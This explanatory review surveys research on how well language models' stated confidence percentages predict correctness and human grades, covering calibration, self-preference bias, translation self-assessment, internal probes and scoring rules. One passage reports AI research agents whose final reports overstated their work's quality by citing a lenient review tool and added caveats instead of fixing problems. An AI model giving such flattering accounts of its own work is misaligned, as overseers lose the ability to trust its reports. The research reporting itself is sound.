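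A useful confidence cut-off can be much lower than 90 percent. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a text without a list of candidates, even when unsure. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time. Someone who dismissed every answer below 50 percent would probably have rejected many correct names. They could know this only from the model's record on the same task.

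On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is almost no guide to whether its answer is right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, confidence and correctness were positively correlated for only one of the six models, Claude Fable 5, and only weakly (0.12). The correlation was indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. Each model had its own usual confidence level, around 68 for Fable 5 and 88 for Gemini, and the figure was a much better indicator of which model had given it than of whether the answer was right.

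The general pattern also holds for tasks less unusual than guessing an author's age from a short answer. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well models spot invented content. Two GPT-6 models were overconfident by 16 and 18 points. Among the other models in the comparison, the test set explained 58 percent of the variation in overconfidence, and the model only 15 percent. A good calibration score on a trivia test is therefore weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on other kinds of questions, and even weaker evidence for a letter, which has no answer key.

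### Asking before the answer or after it

Anna asked for the percentage after the letter. She could also have asked for it first, but the two figures would have meant different things. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as

before: P(right | question)

after: P(right | question, reasoning, answer).

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten. Before each attempt, the best estimate it can give of its chance of success is 60 percent. Once it has an answer, it can assess that answer too, so its estimate should better separate right answers from wrong ones. An ideal model would give close to 100 percent for the six right answers and close to 0 for the four wrong ones.

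*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) measured the difference on nine sets of questions about facts, logic and mathematics. Each model was first told to estimate its chance of success without solving the problem. It then got the problem again, answered it, and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The results for the two commercial models are below.

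| Model and subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

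Asking for the percentage after the model had answered, rather than before, usually helped. The only large change was Sonnet's on mathematics, where its estimates went from no better than chance to fairly good. This makes sense, because a long calculation can reveal difficulties that the question didn't. On logic, Sonnet's later estimates were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Kale also tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their AUROC rose in all 15 combinations of model and subject, but only from an average of 0.59 to 0.62. Across all seven models, calibration error fell in 19 of 21 combinations. Most of the individual changes could be due to chance, but the result is believable because they are consistent.

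The calibration errors are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65 percent of a set, which means at least 35 percent were wrong. A strong model makes far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, so the selection adds wrong answers and makes the model look more overconfident than it normally would. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it compares the confidence given to right and wrong answers regardless of how many there are of each.

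A reasoning model may draft Anna's letter in its chain of thought and then open its visible reply with a percentage. Anna sees the figure before the letter, but the model produced it after the draft. When a model answers directly, a percentage at the top is a forecast, because the model has not yet written the letter.

### Round numbers and the choice of scale

A scale from 0 to 100 offers 101 answers, but models use very few of them. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78 and 92 percent of its replies. The table shows the most common value for three of the models.

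| Model | Favourite value | How often the model gave it | Share right when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | – |

Gemini's "100 percent" was thus less reliable than GPT-5.2's "95 percent". Dai and Wang suspect that a model's favourite value is partly a default rather than the result of weighing up the answer. The percentages still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88 across the six models. But a gap between 90 and 95 percent may only reflect a difference in habit.

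They then changed the scale. They measured how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, adjusting for how good the model is at the task, with 1 as the ideal. A scale from 0 to 20 beat the usual 0 to 100 for every model, including a seventh that they added for this test. The gains were modest, with GPT-5.2 rising from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was the worst for every model, presumably because it had too few levels.

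Other scales showed how strong the habit is. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models should have spread their answers over the new range, with 60 now meaning no confidence at all. Instead they crowded even closer to the top, and GPT-5.2's score dropped to 0.69. On a scale from 0 to 73, more than three quarters of its answers were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a figure well outside the permitted range 21 percent of the time. A model that was reading its confidence off some inner gauge and converting it to the requested units would not do this. (The source of the number is a separate question, which needs evidence from inside the model.)

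### Rewording the request

The wording of the question also affects the percentage. Meyer and colleagues kept each trivia answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in two ways, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100 percent. A consistent model would have given the same figure each time, but the figure moved by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the model and the wording. Between 4 and 9 percent of answers crossed the 80 percent mark. If a company published every answer above 80 percent and sent the rest to a human, the phrasing of the question would determine whether up to one answer in eleven was published.

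Neither rewording was better in general. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. Separating the confidence from the answer also affected the two models differently. DeepSeek was well calibrated when it gave both at once, but underconfident when it judged the fixed answer in response to a second request. Its stated confidence then averaged 78 percent, while 91 percent of its answers were right.

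*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested seven versions of the request for a confidence rating, which varied the scale and replaced "confidence" with words such as "certainty" or "probability". Stated confidence was less stable when this request changed (a stability score of 0.913) than when the prompt asking for the answer changed (0.986). So a small edit to the last line of Anna's prompt may shift the percentage more than a small edit to the request for the letter.

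The percentage may also depend on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by presenting an answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asking for a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. Anna could try something similar by pasting a factual claim from the letter into a new conversation without saying where it came from.

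### Several answers, or reasons first

Two other changes to the prompt aim to make the model consider that it might be wrong. One, known as top-k, asks for several candidate answers with a probability for each. If the model writes that the deadline might be 14 days or 28, it has the competing answer in its input when it gives the probabilities. Wang and colleagues compare prompts that include this method and a reasons-first prompt, and conclude that the way of asking affects how good a model's self-assessment appears to be. That is a reason not to compare percentages from different prompts, but it doesn't show that listing candidates makes the percentages more accurate.

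In the trivia test, Meyer and colleagues also measured confidence by having each model answer every question three more times from scratch and taking the share of new answers that agreed with the original. This method did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, well below what the models achieved by stating a percentage. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra answers, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. A model that has learned something false will tend to repeat it, so agreement between its answers can't reveal that kind of mistake.

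The nearest controlled comparison that bears on the reasons comes from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, at the high one. Some of the gain may have come from better answers rather than better judgment of them, because the Brier score rewards both.

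Giving reasons can also lead a model to a confident mistake. Wang and Zhao prompt for reasons before the percentage, yet most of the errors still came with high confidence. In their example of overthinking, the model reasoned from a right answer to a wrong one and reported 90 percent confidence.

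## Does the percentage predict the mark a grader would give?

Unlike a trivia answer, an essay or a letter isn't right or wrong as a whole. Nobody can check "85 percent confident" unless the prompt explains what outcome the figure refers to.

The model might be giving the text a mark, 85 out of 100, rather than a probability. The two can differ widely. If every grader would give Anna's letter exactly 7 out of 10, its mark is 70 percent, but the chance that it gets at least 7 is 100 percent.

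### Giving the figure something to predict

Anna could fix this by changing the last line of her prompt to "State the probability that a grader who doesn't know who wrote this letter will give it at least 7 out of 10." If M is the grader's mark, the model should then estimate

p = P(M ≥ 7 | request, letter).

She would also need to say who the grader is and what the mark is for, because a housing adviser and an English teacher could reasonably disagree about the same letter. The grader should see the request and the letter but not the model's reasons or its percentage, because either might influence the mark.

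The correct percentage depends on the pass mark as well as the grader. Suppose 100 graders read the letter, and 95 give it at least 6, 80 at least 7 and 35 at least 8. The correct figure is then 95 percent if the pass mark is 6, 80 percent if it is 7 and 35 percent if it is 8.

A narrower question would be easier to interpret. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) survey research on stories and language models in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, and recommend developing measures of individual features of a narrative rather than a single benchmark for its quality. Anna could likewise ask for the chance that a grader will find the letter polite, or the chance that the grader will find the request clear.

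A direct test would have a model write many texts and state such a probability for each, then have people mark the texts blind. A literature search found no such test, though one may exist. The available evidence is indirect and concerns how models mark stories and essays, and whether they can detect errors in translations and in their own grading.

### Inflated figures and uninformative ones

A model's confidence in its writing, like its confidence in a factual answer, can have poor calibration, poor discrimination or both. In an invented example, a model writes six letters, a blind grader marks them, and an experimenter tries two ways of asking the model for a probability.

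| Letter | Grader's mark | At least 7? | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Yes | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | Yes | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | 92% | 60% |
| 4 | 6 | No | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | No | 85% | 60% |
| 6 | 4 | No | 80% | 40% |

Half the letters pass, with a mark of at least 7. With the first wording, the model's average confidence is about 90 percent, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. But it gives every passing letter a higher percentage than every failing one, so the AUROC is 1. With the second wording, its average confidence is 50 percent, which matches the pass rate, but the percentages don't separate passing letters from failing ones, and the AUROC is 0.5.

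The inflated figures are more useful. After seeing a few dozen marks, Anna could learn that a figure above 90 means a probable pass and anything lower a probable fail. She couldn't correct the second set this way, because its figures contain no information about the marks.

### How well could any prediction do?

Graders disagree with each other, which limits how accurate a prediction can be. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which two people marked the same university exam answers blind. Their marks correlated at between 0.47 and 0.72.

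If each mark is the text's true quality plus the grader's own random error, and two graders' marks correlate at r, then a perfect judge of quality would correlate at only √r with one grader's marks, or about 0.71 when r = 0.5. A model that fails to predict one person's mark may therefore have judged the text quite well. A fair test would average the marks of several graders.

Graders of national exams also disagree. Two graders mark each school-leaving essay in Estonia, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30 percent. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened for 8.5 percent of 7,672 students in 2024. Because graders disagree, a well-calibrated probability of passing should seldom be close to 0 or 100 percent for a text near the pass mark.

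### Two hundred stories

To predict the mark for its own story, a model has to judge the story roughly as a reader would. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared a model's judgments with people's in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They took 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum where users write stories from short premises. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 stories each from other premises on the forum. Then 115 people and another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, with no labels showing who or what had written them. The table gives the average ratings for four of the qualities.

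| Quality | People on human stories | People on AI stories | Llama on human stories | Llama on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the two sets about equally. They gave the AI stories slightly higher averages on ten of the eleven qualities, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail) were too large to attribute to chance. Llama rated the AI stories higher on all eleven, and none of those differences is likely to be due to chance.

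Llama gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, while people gave an average of 3.27. It also gave all of them full marks for five other qualities, so its scores could not show which of these stories readers would like best. Its ratings of human-written stories varied more but agreed only weakly with people's. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

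The preference for AI stories is less uniform than eleven out of eleven suggests. For overall creativity, Llama rated AI stories 0.10 points higher than human ones, almost the same gap as in people's ratings (0.11). Llama's difference was statistically significant only because its scores hardly varied. The true gap may have been larger, since no story could score more than 5. The bias is clearer for novelty, where Llama rated AI stories 0.70 points higher and people rated them 0.15 points higher.

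Llama also seems to have meant something different by "creativity" than people did. People's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while Llama's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise. A model that rates creativity this way would probably be too confident about a long, detailed story with a predictable ending.

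The human ratings also have weaknesses. Each story had only about two ratings, and 91 percent of the raters were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian or English. Gemini translated the human stories into Italian, while the models that wrote the AI stories translated their own. The two sets also had different premises. These weaknesses make it less certain that the human and AI stories were nearly equal, but they don't explain why Llama gave so many perfect scores. A stronger judge than Llama might also have come closer to people's ratings.

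### Nineteen perfect essays

Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 school-leaving essays in Estonian, on freedom of speech and hate speech. Nineteen received the full 27 points and the other received 26. The average for 764 students who had taken a trial version of the exam was 13.95.

But the students' average came from human graders, while the perfect scores came from GPT-4.1 itself, the only grader of the 20 essays. With the same grading prompt, GPT-4.1 gave the students an average of 18.2, so the fair comparison is between 26.95 and 18.2. The change of grader accounts for a little over four points of the apparent 13-point gap.

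Several things could explain the remaining 8.75 points. The essays may really have been better than the students', since the prompt for writing them included the grading criteria, rewritten as advice, and the students may not have tried hard in a trial exam. GPT-4.1 may also have favored its own style. Karjus and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a direct comparison of students and machines, partly because students write under time pressure.

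If GPT-4.1 had predicted full marks for each essay, it would have predicted its own grades almost perfectly. But that would be little evidence of what an Estonian teacher would give. A model's predictions and grades can agree because they share the same mistakes, so a test of stated confidence needs an outside grader.

A study of British students' work suggests that Anna couldn't correct for a lenient model by subtracting a few points. Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three universities. All three models gave the weakest work too high a mark and the strongest too low a mark. Taking five points off everything would help with weak work but make the marks for excellent work even less accurate.

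Agreement with human graders also depended on the university. GPT-5.4 ranked the Cambridge assignments fairly similarly to the university's markers, with a correlation of 0.67, which is within the range for two human markers. At Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, the best models' correlations were near or below the bottom of that range. Combining the three models' marks did not reliably help, because they tended to be wrong in the same direction. If Anna asks other models for a second and third opinion, she may therefore become more confident without getting closer to the mark a human grader would give.

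### Its own text or any AI text?

Self-preference bias is a model's tendency to rate its own text, or text like it, above what human judges would give. It is easy to confuse a model's preference for its own writing with a preference for AI writing in general. Tutone and colleagues describe Llama's scores as self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. Their result shows a preference for text by other models. GPT-4.1 did grade its own essays, but no other model or person graded them, so the Estonian result can't isolate either kind of preference. (Tutone and colleagues cite earlier research on the narrower bias, including a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng.)

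To separate the two, an experimenter could have two models, X and Y, each judge both models' texts. Let s(X, Y) be the average score that X gives to texts by Y. Then

self-preference = [s(X, X) − s(X, Y)] − [s(Y, X) − s(Y, Y)].

Suppose X gives its own texts 9 and Y's texts 8, while Y gives X's texts 8 and its own 9. The result is (9 − 8) − (8 − 9) = 2, so the two models together favor their own texts by two points. If X wrote better, Y would also score X's texts higher, and the difference would cancel out. Now suppose both models also give human texts a 6, although human graders rate all three sets equally. Each model then scores even the other model's texts two points above human texts. The formula leaves out this preference for AI text because it only compares scores for texts by X and Y, which are both models.

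The effect of each bias depends on what Anna asks. If she asks the model to choose between its letter and one she wrote herself, either bias could lead it to choose its own. If she asks it to choose between its letter and another model's, a general preference for AI text would make little difference, but a preference for its own text could determine the choice. If she asks for the chance of a good mark from a human grader, both biases could raise the figure.

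Removing the names from the texts doesn't guarantee a blind test, because the models Desai and colleagues tested could often name a text's human or AI author. A model might recognise its own letter, or prefer the style without recognising it. The Claude models they tested generally understated their confidence in these identifications, and Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80 percent confidence in only 0.3 percent of answers. A model that is cautious about identifying authors may still judge the quality of a text poorly.

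### Doubts about single words

Like an essay, a translation can be good in many ways, but people can still mark particular words as wrong. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) used such marks to test whether models can identify where their translations fail. The study is one of the closest substitutes for a direct test of confidence in writing.

Marashian and colleagues took translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian by two open models, Aya23 and Llama 3 70B. For each model and language, human annotators had already marked the errors in 634 translations, from unnatural phrasing to serious changes of meaning. The researchers counted marked tokens as wrong and all others as right. They used 100 translations per language to set up the test and the other 534 for the results.

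They then asked each model about its translations in five ways:

- **List:** name every passage that might be wrong.
- **Number per word:** rate each word from 0 to 1.
- **Label per word:** choose one of six labels for each word, from "very uncertain" to "very certain".
- **Number per token:** rate each token from 0 to 1.
- **Label per token:** choose one of the same six labels for each token.

They converted the labels to numbers in steps of 0.2, from 0 for "very uncertain" to 1 for "very certain". Every method except the list needed a separate question for each word or token.

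For comparison, they used two signals from inside the model. One was the probability the model gave each token when it wrote the translation. The other was entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. Entropy is low when one token is far more likely than the rest and high when many are plausible.

To measure error detection, they set a cut-off for each method below which a token counted as suspect. They then calculated

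F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of suspect tokens that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong tokens that the method finds. The table shows averages over the five languages. Higher F1 is better, and lower calibration error is better.

| Method | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama 3 | Calibration error, Aya23 | Calibration error, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
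| Random guess | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| List | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number per word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label per word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Number per token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Label per token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Every method beat random guessing, but none found errors well. An F1 of 0.13 could mean that a translation has 10 wrong words and the model flags 20 words, only 2 of which are wrong. Someone who checked only the flagged words would spend most of their time on correct words and miss most of the errors.

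The labels were much better calibrated than the numbers, but this doesn't show that models express doubt better in words, because the instructions also differed. The requests for numbers included instructions to look for subtle shifts in tone and style, and to mark even understandable phrases that the model could improve. The requests for labels were less strict. A model that follows the stricter instructions will express more doubt, including about words that the annotators accepted.

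The main problem was too much doubt. In a preliminary check on Llama 3, words and tokens were right more often than the model's confidence implied. The score for random guessing suggests that only about one token in twenty was wrong, so a model that called everything "very certain" would have had a calibration error of about 0.05. That is lower than the calibration error of any of the five methods, but such a model would not find any mistakes. Labels also lost their advantage on AUROC, where numbers per word scored 0.60 and 0.62 for the two models and labels per word scored 0.53 and 0.59.

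The models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their internal signals. The highest correlation for any combination of method, model and language was 0.18 with token probability and 0.19 with entropy. These low correlations don't necessarily mean the stated figures are unreliable. Marashian and colleagues point out that token probability measures competition between alternatives, not the chance of an error. A token can have a low probability just because the model could have chosen a good synonym.

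One of their examples shows the difference. A model translated an archaic English sentence about ploughing fields into Russian as "My fields are being irrigated". The first token of the correct word for "my" had a probability of only 0.086. The wrong verb was four tokens long, and the last three had probabilities of about 0.9, presumably because the beginning of the word made the rest easy to predict. But the model correctly labelled the first two words "very certain" and the verb "very uncertain". A reader relying on the probabilities would have questioned "my" and trusted the end of "irrigated" most.

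Anna's letter has many such alternatives. The model could have written "Would you be able to" instead of "Could you please", and neither would be a mistake just because the probability was split between them. If a program displayed the token probabilities to her, they would mostly show where the model had a choice of words.

Marashian and colleagues did not tell the models that they were judging their own work. To avoid biasing the judgment, the prompt attributed each translation to "an LLM". The results therefore don't show whether the models would have been more confident about a translation that they recognised as their own, or had just written in the same conversation. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may find more errors. The standard is also narrower than a mark for an essay, since a letter with no wrong words can still be dull or ill-judged.

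### Does a model know when its grade is wrong?

Even if a model can't reliably predict a human mark, its confidence might still indicate when it is likely to be wrong. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on students' answers in chemistry and other sciences. Seven open models gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer met an item in the marking scheme, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers then compared the verdicts with the correct labels.

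They also measured confidence by having the model grade the same answer five times and counting how often the grades matched, and by reading the probability the model gave to the word "yes" or "no". The stated confidence was the best calibrated of the three, with an average error of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for repeated grading and 0.235 for the word's probability. Repeated grading also took five times as much computation. All five grades matched in nearly nine cases out of ten, so this method usually gave the maximum confidence whether the grade was right or wrong.

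Stated confidence still separated right grades from wrong ones poorly. Its AUROC averaged between 0.61 and 0.64 on the three sets of answers for the larger models, and was below 0.60 for the small ones. The best model overall, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.668. When the researchers pooled stated confidence with the word probabilities, 86 percent of the values were above 0.8, but the models' verdicts were right only about three quarters of the time.

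A school might want to accept the confident grades automatically and send the rest to a teacher. To keep errors among the accepted grades at or below 5 percent, it could accept no more than about 20 percent of all grades, even with the best combination of model and subject. These grades were also for single points in a marking scheme, which are much closer to right-or-wrong questions than the overall quality of an essay is.

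Stated confidence may be even less useful for whole assignments. Corsi and colleagues asked three models to state their confidence in each mark, but found the stated values uninformative and left them out of the analysis. These models were newer and generally stronger than those that graded the science answers, so better models alone don't seem to solve the problem.

Confidence can be informative when the question is narrower. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model and human annotators decided which of two stories was more similar to a third, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the model gave a 2 or a 3, it agreed with people about as often as it would have by chance. When it gave a 5, as it did for most of the stories, it agreed with confident annotators at least 94 percent of the time. A 4 was harder to interpret, because agreement was moderate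 when the annotators were unsure but no better than chance when they were confident. People can often agree on whether two stories are similar, even if they would disagree about which one is better.

### A weak reject for a rejected paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents worked for up to six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers, wrote up their results and reviewed their own write-ups. The researchers who had written the original papers then scored one write-up 2 out of 6, a reject, and the other 1 out of 6, a strong reject, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

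The agents also had to review their own drafts. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent never recommended accepting its own draft and usually rated it a "weak reject". It was right not to recommend acceptance, but it underestimated how bad the paper was. The agents could also consult outside AI review tools, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient one. That tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited this in their final reports. The reports therefore gave a better impression of the work than the self-reviews supported.

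Two papers are far too few to estimate how inflated such ratings usually are, and the agents gave verdicts rather than percentages. The human reviewers also knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question, as members of the research team acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

The written criticism in the self-reviews was more useful than the verdicts because it identified many of the problems the experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the research. Anna might likewise learn more about her letter by asking what a strict reader would object to than by asking for a percentage. If the model replied that her prompt never mentioned the drip getting faster, she could check that herself.

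## Where does the percentage come from, and can training improve self-reports?

A model that states 90 percent confidence for nearly every answer may have no information about which answers are wrong, or its hidden states may contain that information but the stated figure doesn't reflect it. This matters for training, because a model can't learn to report information it doesn't have.

Probes help separate the two explanations. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave close to the maximum confidence 97.7 percent of the time, and its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554). A probe on the last layer of its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.805, so the model had information about whether its answers were right that was mostly missing from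 the percentages it gave.

In other cases the percentage is informative but miscalibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with a forecasting model's stated confidence. The two separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe's calibration error was 0.044 and the model's was 0.093. Forecasts that the model rated at 93 percent came true 70 percent of the time. A user with enough past results could correct those percentages, but correcting Gemma's would not make them informative.

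As with plans, a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. The probe might work just because questions about obscure people are hard. Researchers have therefore also changed the hidden states to see whether the percentage changes.

### Worked out during the answer, looked up later

A model might judge its answer only when asked for a figure, or it might assess the answer as it writes and look up the result afterwards. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas on Gemma 3 27B, mainly with trivia questions. The prompt contained the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. The instructions came after the line break, so they could not affect the model's hidden state there.

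Steering that state towards high or low confidence nevertheless raised or lowered the rating, while steering the next token had no effect. Steering also worked at the final colon, but in later layers, as expected if the information travels from the line break to the colon. The researchers then took the state at the line break from an answer the model had rated low and put it into a run with an answer it had rated high. The rating fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same.

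They also blocked information from passing directly between certain tokens. When they blocked it from the question and answer to the final colon, the first token of the rating changed in about 10 percent of cases, no more than in a control. When they blocked it from the line break to the final colon, that token changed in about 21 percent. Blocking the line break had an effect only with a shortened prompt, perhaps because in the original prompt the information also passed through the hundred or so tokens of instructions. Kumaran and colleagues think the lookup is the main route but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in a Qwen model and largely the same one in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

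The percentage is therefore more like a self-report than the remark about busy landlords is, because it depends partly on a state that formed before anyone asked for it. But most answers in these experiments were only a few tokens long, and nobody has shown that a model forms a similar assessment of a whole letter.

The assessment also reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10 percent of the variation in the ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38 percent. Even so, the ratings were slightly less accurate than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

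### Two directions and a push upwards

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied the geometry of hidden states to find out why a model's stated percentage doesn't show when its answer is likely to be wrong, even if the model can tell. They trained one simple probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe is a weighted sum, so its weights define a direction. Miao and Ungar compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

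In Qwen2.5-7B the similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This suggests that the model represents its likelihood of being right separately from the confidence it states, but the evidence is limited, because the probes' weights can be perpendicular even when their predictions rise and fall together. A second method, which compared the average states for high and low values, gave a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence.

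With the same method, the similarity fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked the model to solve the problem and rate its confidence together. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But they recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the combined request must have been enough to produce the reversal. Kale found that figures given after an answer usually distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than figures given before it, so it doesn't follow from the reversal that Anna should ask for her percentage separately.

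Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give a more direct explanation for inflated figures in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They studied two models with three billion parameters, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confident and wrong, they replaced its answer with the correct one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. In some cases this sharply lowered its confidence. They used those cases to trace which parts of the model had made high numbers more likely relative to low ones.

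A small circuit, or set of connected parts, produced most of the effect. In the Qwen model, 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections were enough to reproduce over 70 percent of the effect, and removing them eliminated at least 74 percent of the preference for high numbers. The circuit had much the same parts for all three sets of questions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

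They then weakened the circuit's output while the models rated their answers. On one set of trivia questions, the calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. A model can also reach an error as low as Llama's by stating its average accuracy every time, and a comparison with a slightly weaker setting suggests that something like this happened. At that setting, Llama's calibration error was higher (0.063 instead of 0.020), but its Brier score was better (0.146 instead of 0.161). The stronger setting seems to have lowered Llama's average confidence while erasing some of the differences in confidence between answers.

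These results fit together if a model's stated confidence reflects both an assessment it makes as it writes and a bias towards high numbers that has little to do with that assessment. The strength of each influence probably varies between models. Gemma 3 27B's ratings were fairly informative, while the small models that Zhao and colleagues studied were badly overconfident.

### Does internal confidence affect what the model does?

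A signal in the hidden states might not influence the model's decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting models decline to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers measured its confidence from the probability it gave to the option it chose. It then saw the same questions with an added option to decline, which it chose 56.6 percent of the time. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic.

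They then steered Gemma 3 27B's hidden states from low to high confidence. As they did, the share of questions it declined fell from 66.5 to 7.0 percent. The accuracy of the answers it gave also fell, from 59.2 to 53.7 percent, because it attempted questions it would otherwise have declined.

A weakness of the steering result is that the vector may partly represent a preference for answering, since the researchers built it from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. Their analysis attributes about two thirds of the effect to confidence shifting from declining to the real options, and about a quarter to a change in how much confidence the model required to answer.

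In all four models tested, the confidence a model stated in a separate request also helped to predict which questions it would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the option probabilities. Stated confidence was nevertheless worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The percentage can therefore reflect something that influences the model's behavior and still be a poor indicator of whether its answer is correct.

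### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

If the model has information about how likely its answer is to be right, training might teach it to express that information. Trainers see only whether the answer was right, not its true probability of being right, so they need a reward that is highest on average when the model reports its confidence honestly. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

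The Brier score is one. Suppose an answer has a true probability η of being right and the model states p. With probability η the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − p)². Otherwise the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η).

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states. The other term is zero when p = η and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability.

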